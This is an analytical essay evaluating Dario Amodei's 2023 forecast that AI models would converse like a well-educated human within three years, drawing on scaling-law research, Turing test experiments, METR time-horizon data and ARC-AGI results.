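In April 2026, fourteen researchers wrote in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) that they "still do not know" why the loss falls as a power law or what determines the exponent. As the title shows, they are optimistic that a theory will be found. One of them, Eric Michaud, had proposed one of the long-tail theories in 2023. They credit Cagnetta and colleagues with progress, but say that no theory can yet reliably predict exponents across realistic settings from the data and the design of the network. They think the regularity of the loss strongly suggests that "a simple underlying explanation remains to be found."

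The papers published since then have not settled the matter. In October, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* still described scaling laws as "largely empirical". Amodei's 2023 answer therefore remains correct in December 2026, although researchers now know several mechanisms that can produce a smooth curve, with and without a long tail in the data. Some of these theories give exponents that others can check, but researchers do not know which of these mechanisms sets the exponents of the largest models.

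### Reinforcement learning

All these theories concern pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now follow it with a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to how well it does. Patel interviewed Amodei again in February 2026 and repeated his opening question from 2023. He said the question had become more complicated because there was "no publicly known scaling law" for reinforcement learning.

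Amodei replied that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He said other companies had published results in which a model's score on mathematics contests rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training time, and that Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks.

This regularity is looser than a power law in the loss. It means each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. If one increase takes a model from 40% to 60%, the next takes it to 80% and the one after that to 100%, where the trend has to stop. A power law in the reducible loss has no such limit. The scores also depend on which questions the examiners choose, and Amodei gave no exponent or formula to predict them.

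Amodei said that his view of scaling had not changed since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its main claim was that clever new techniques matter very little and that only about seven things matter much. The first four are computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is a goal that can keep driving improvement as scale increases, such as predicting text or succeeding at a task. The last two concern keeping the calculations numerically stable.

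The hypothesis can help a company decide what to spend money on, and it can be tested. It would be weakened if progress stopped until somebody invented a fundamentally new method, while steady gains from reinforcement learning count in its favour. But it doesn't explain why more computing power lowers the loss, or specify how quickly, so it would fit an exponent of 0.05 as well as one of 0.5. It is also compatible with both the theory based on text and the theory based on networks.

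Amodei used the list to predict how reinforcement learning would develop. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 began to generalise after training on a broad sample of the internet. He expected reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as it spread from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.

Patel asked why models should need so much specialised training if they were learning as people do. Amodei agreed that this was a puzzle and said it applied to pre-training too, because models read trillions of tokens while people encounter far fewer words. He suggested that training a model falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, since a model, unlike a brain, starts from random numbers. "I don't know the full answer to this," he said, though he thought it probably did not matter.

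## Did models come to resemble a well-educated human within three years?

The forecast window ran from August 2025 to August 2026. People have read the forecast to mean that a model would pass as human, that it would show an educated person's competence through an hour of conversation, or that AI would reach human level in general. Amodei's words best support the second reading, because he never said people would mistake the model for a human. He also treated the larger effects on research and the economy as later thresholds. Most of the experiments, however, tested whether models could pass as human.

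### Passing as human

In a three-party Turing test, a judge chats with a human and a machine at once and must say which is the human. A judge who guesses at random mistakes the machine for the human half the time, so 50% is the usual pass mark. In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that two language models had reached it. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, came out in May 2026 and added a longer test.

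In the original test, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. A typical conversation had only eight messages. Some models received a minimal prompt to convince the judge that they were human. Others received a longer prompt that also described a persona. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Prompt | 5-minute test | 15-minute test |
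|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | none (fixed rules) | 23% | 17% |

Judges usually identified ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, as the machine, so they were not just guessing. Yet in almost three games out of four, they judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human instead of the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a model can fit that idea of a human better than a real person does.

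The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture, wrote in slang and lacked broad knowledge of the world. Without it, GPT-4.5 did about half as well. Judges mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. When they noticed ignorance, they took it as a human trait, usually correctly. One judge chose a partner who "didn't know something that any AI should know". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models won by making mistakes as a human would. The test measures how well a model imitates the kind of person a judge expects to meet, so a model that talked like a well-educated person might have done worse.

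The five-minute results came before the forecast window opened. The 15-minute test falls inside it, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The longer test involved 205 people and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. Even with the extra time, the judges did not beat chance against either language model. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding.

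A Finnish experiment came closest to that length. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran 36 games in Finnish that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and the spoken language differs markedly from the written one. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 wrong and 3 too unsure to count. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but only two of the 23 assessments that relied on it were correct.

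The games were long, but each judge asked only about five questions while also acting as a respondent. The model was given the rough length of the human's answer and matched it. It was also prompted, in text written by ChatGPT, to appear ordinary rather than intelligent. With so few judges, the result is statistically compatible with people being right about twice as often as they are wrong. The test also didn't include a weak chatbot like ELIZA to show that the judges could recognise a machine at all.

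Models were easier to tell apart from people in other formats. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put people and models together in three-minute group chats, and the human judges were right about 72% of the time, though only 17 people took part. In spoken dialogue, *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that listeners were about 73% accurate overall. Expert judges may also notice things that others miss. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model used the slang and got the facts right, but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

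The strictest well-known version of the Turing test is still unsettled. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass by the end of 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Its median rank for humanness must also be at least as high as those of two of the three people. Each interview is eight times as long as in the longer test by Jones and Bergen, so judges don't have to decide after only a few questions.

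The bet remains open. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. The estimate at that time for another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029. These forecasters evidently did not think the five-minute results had settled whether an AI could pass the harder test.

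By the start of the forecast window, models given suitable instructions could pass as human in short written conversations. This went beyond Amodei's forecast and would have surprised Mowshowitz, who in 2023 expected people to keep recognising the machine. It is still unknown whether a model could pass as human through an hour of determined questioning by an expert.

### An educated person's competence

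None of these experiments asked judges how educated the model seemed. The evidence for competence comes from elsewhere, and some of it is testimony.

Knowledge was the least doubtful part of the resemblance, although the personas used in the Turing tests limited how much of it appeared in the models' answers. When Patel interviewed him again in February 2026, Amodei said that a trained model's knowledge was "way broader than mine", and gave Japanese samurai, baseball and electronics as examples. His company makes such models, but few people would dispute the point.

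The weaknesses he listed in 2023 are more informative because they show what still separated models from an educated person. He told Patel that models sometimes made "really dumb mistakes", were poor at correcting their errors and could not carry out extended tasks. He also mentioned that another podcast host had found them "kind of mid", worth a B or a B minus.

Models became much better at completing long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures this ability by a time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27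 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If growth between those two figures was steady, the horizon passed two hours around the start of the forecast window and reached about 16 hours by the end, though this is only a rough estimate because the tasks changed.

An hour-long conversation differs from a programming task that takes an hour, and is in some ways easier because the other person can correct a mistake before the model builds on it. But a model that could work alone for hours had largely overcome the trouble with extended tasks that Amodei described in 2023.

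Some evidence from within the three years suggests that models fell short. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a test made of small interactive environments with no written instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. This counts against the looser version of Amodei's forecast, in which the model would sound like an educated human "across the board". It counts less against the version about conversation, because a person could talk with a model for an hour without finding out that it was bad at unfamiliar puzzles.

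That gap closed quickly, but mostly after the forecast's three years had ended. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup in November, according to ARC Prize. The difference between setups suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of earlier reasoning.

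Models still made elementary mistakes after the three years had passed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

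An hour's conversation could expose this weakness. A model that answered 30 such questions with 97% accuracy would have a 60% chance of making at least one mistake. Most people would see fewer mistakes, because ordinary conversation contains far fewer questions like these, but someone who knew where to probe would probably find one. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a conversation about photographs or diagrams would go worse than one about history.

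Personal experience would be another weak point. Amodei observed in 2023 that chatbots lack "a long life of prior experience", and a model asked about its childhood still has to invent one or admit it never had one. This lack of experience would reveal that it is a model, but has little to do with education.

Patel's judgment is useful because he had tried for years to use the models in his own work and had often found them lacking. In February 2026, halfway through the window, he told Amodei that the forecast had been right. His complaints were about the models' inability to improve with practice. When he asked a model to choose the best clips from a transcript, it did "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he could not train it to do better over the following months as he could a human employee.

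On balance, the forecast came true for written conversation, probably near the start of the forecast window. By then a model could discuss most subjects for an hour or longer at least as well as an educated person, with occasional lapses that such a person would not make. The claim about ability "across the board" held up less well. Although models knew more than any educated human, as late as March 2026 they still failed almost completely at some puzzles that people could solve.

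### Human-level AI and the "country of geniuses"

Patel was "unsatisfied" even though he thought Amodei had been right. He had assumed that a system that could talk like an educated person for an hour could also automate much of white-collar work. Amodei had warned him in 2023 that these were different thresholds. Patel's disappointment came from his own assumption, but it also shows that a model's ability to hold such a conversation is a poor guide to its economic effects.

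Amodei did not think the broader threshold had been reached either, telling Patel in the same conversation, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." But in September 2026, just after the three-year window closed, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society pointed out that neither specified a definition or a test.

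Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027 goes beyond human level. On the Effective Altruism Forum, other users debated Fenwick's view that it differed from the 2023 remark. One considered a "generally well-educated human" and a "highly intelligent" person more or less the same, and had never seen Amodei explain the distinction. Another replied that the 2023 remark was about talking like a smart human, while the "geniuses" forecast was about doing original scientific research.

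The second user had the better argument, because Amodei's later description requires much more than intelligence. The systems would surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, work on their own for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. The two forecasts are easy to confuse because their dates overlap from January to August 2026.

The later forecast met more skepticism. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post took "powerful AI", Anthropic's term for AGI, to mean systems that could do virtually all AI research without human help and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. It proposed calling the forecast false if AI obviously couldn't do this work by the start of July 2027.

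Redwood Research argued mainly that Anthropic's forecast required progress much faster than the existing trend. METR's data at the time implied a time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026. Redwood estimated that, for the forecast to be on schedule, AI would need to succeed by September 2026 at most engineering tasks that take a decent human engineer many months. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is higher than the trend predicted, even on harder tasks, so Redwood was somewhat too pessimistic about the pace. But 27 hours is only three or four working days, far short of many months. The deadline has not passed, but the evidence so far favours the sceptics on the early 2027 date.

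### Amodei's own review

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there." He described models advancing from a smart high school student to a smart college student and then to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work. He said coding had gone further, a direction he doubted he would have predicted. He was also surprised by how few people outside the industry recognised how far the technology had come.

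An error of a year or two is small over a decade but large for a forecast of two or three years, since a model that arrived two years late would have missed the window. His review therefore gives only loose support to the 2023 remark, which turned out to be off by less than that.

Whether such a forecast counts as correct also depends on who judges it. Early in 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judged late that year that this had not happened, although it called the situation complicated. Amodei told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that people had misread him as saying that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. As with his 2023 remark, Amodei did not specify in advance how to check the prediction.

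In 2026, Amodei was more explicit about his uncertainty over when the "country of geniuses" would arrive than he had been about the hour of conversation. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. His hunch was one to two years, or perhaps one to three, but he called that "more like a 50/50 thing". By his new estimate, an arrival as late as early 2029 would not surprise him much. He also allowed that his earlier date could be off by a year or two.

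### How much credit does the forecast deserve?

Amodei's exception for a safety slowdown, which would have excused a failed forecast, was not needed because models reached the conversation threshold. METR's time horizons also show no general slowdown that might have made the forecast look harder to fulfil than it was.

The word "could" makes the forecast hard to score. A person might say that it could happen in two or three years whether they thought the chance was 20% or 80%. The outcome supports the 80% estimate four times as strongly as the 20% estimate, but it is unclear from Amodei's wording which was closer to his own. If models had still been unable to hold such a conversation in August 2026, he could truthfully have replied that he had only called it possible.

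One correct prediction is not much evidence that Amodei's probabilities are reliable. But he was right to treat the threshold as close at a time when he rated Claude as an intern in most areas. His success is weaker evidence for his later dates, because an hour of good conversation requires far less than months of independent research.
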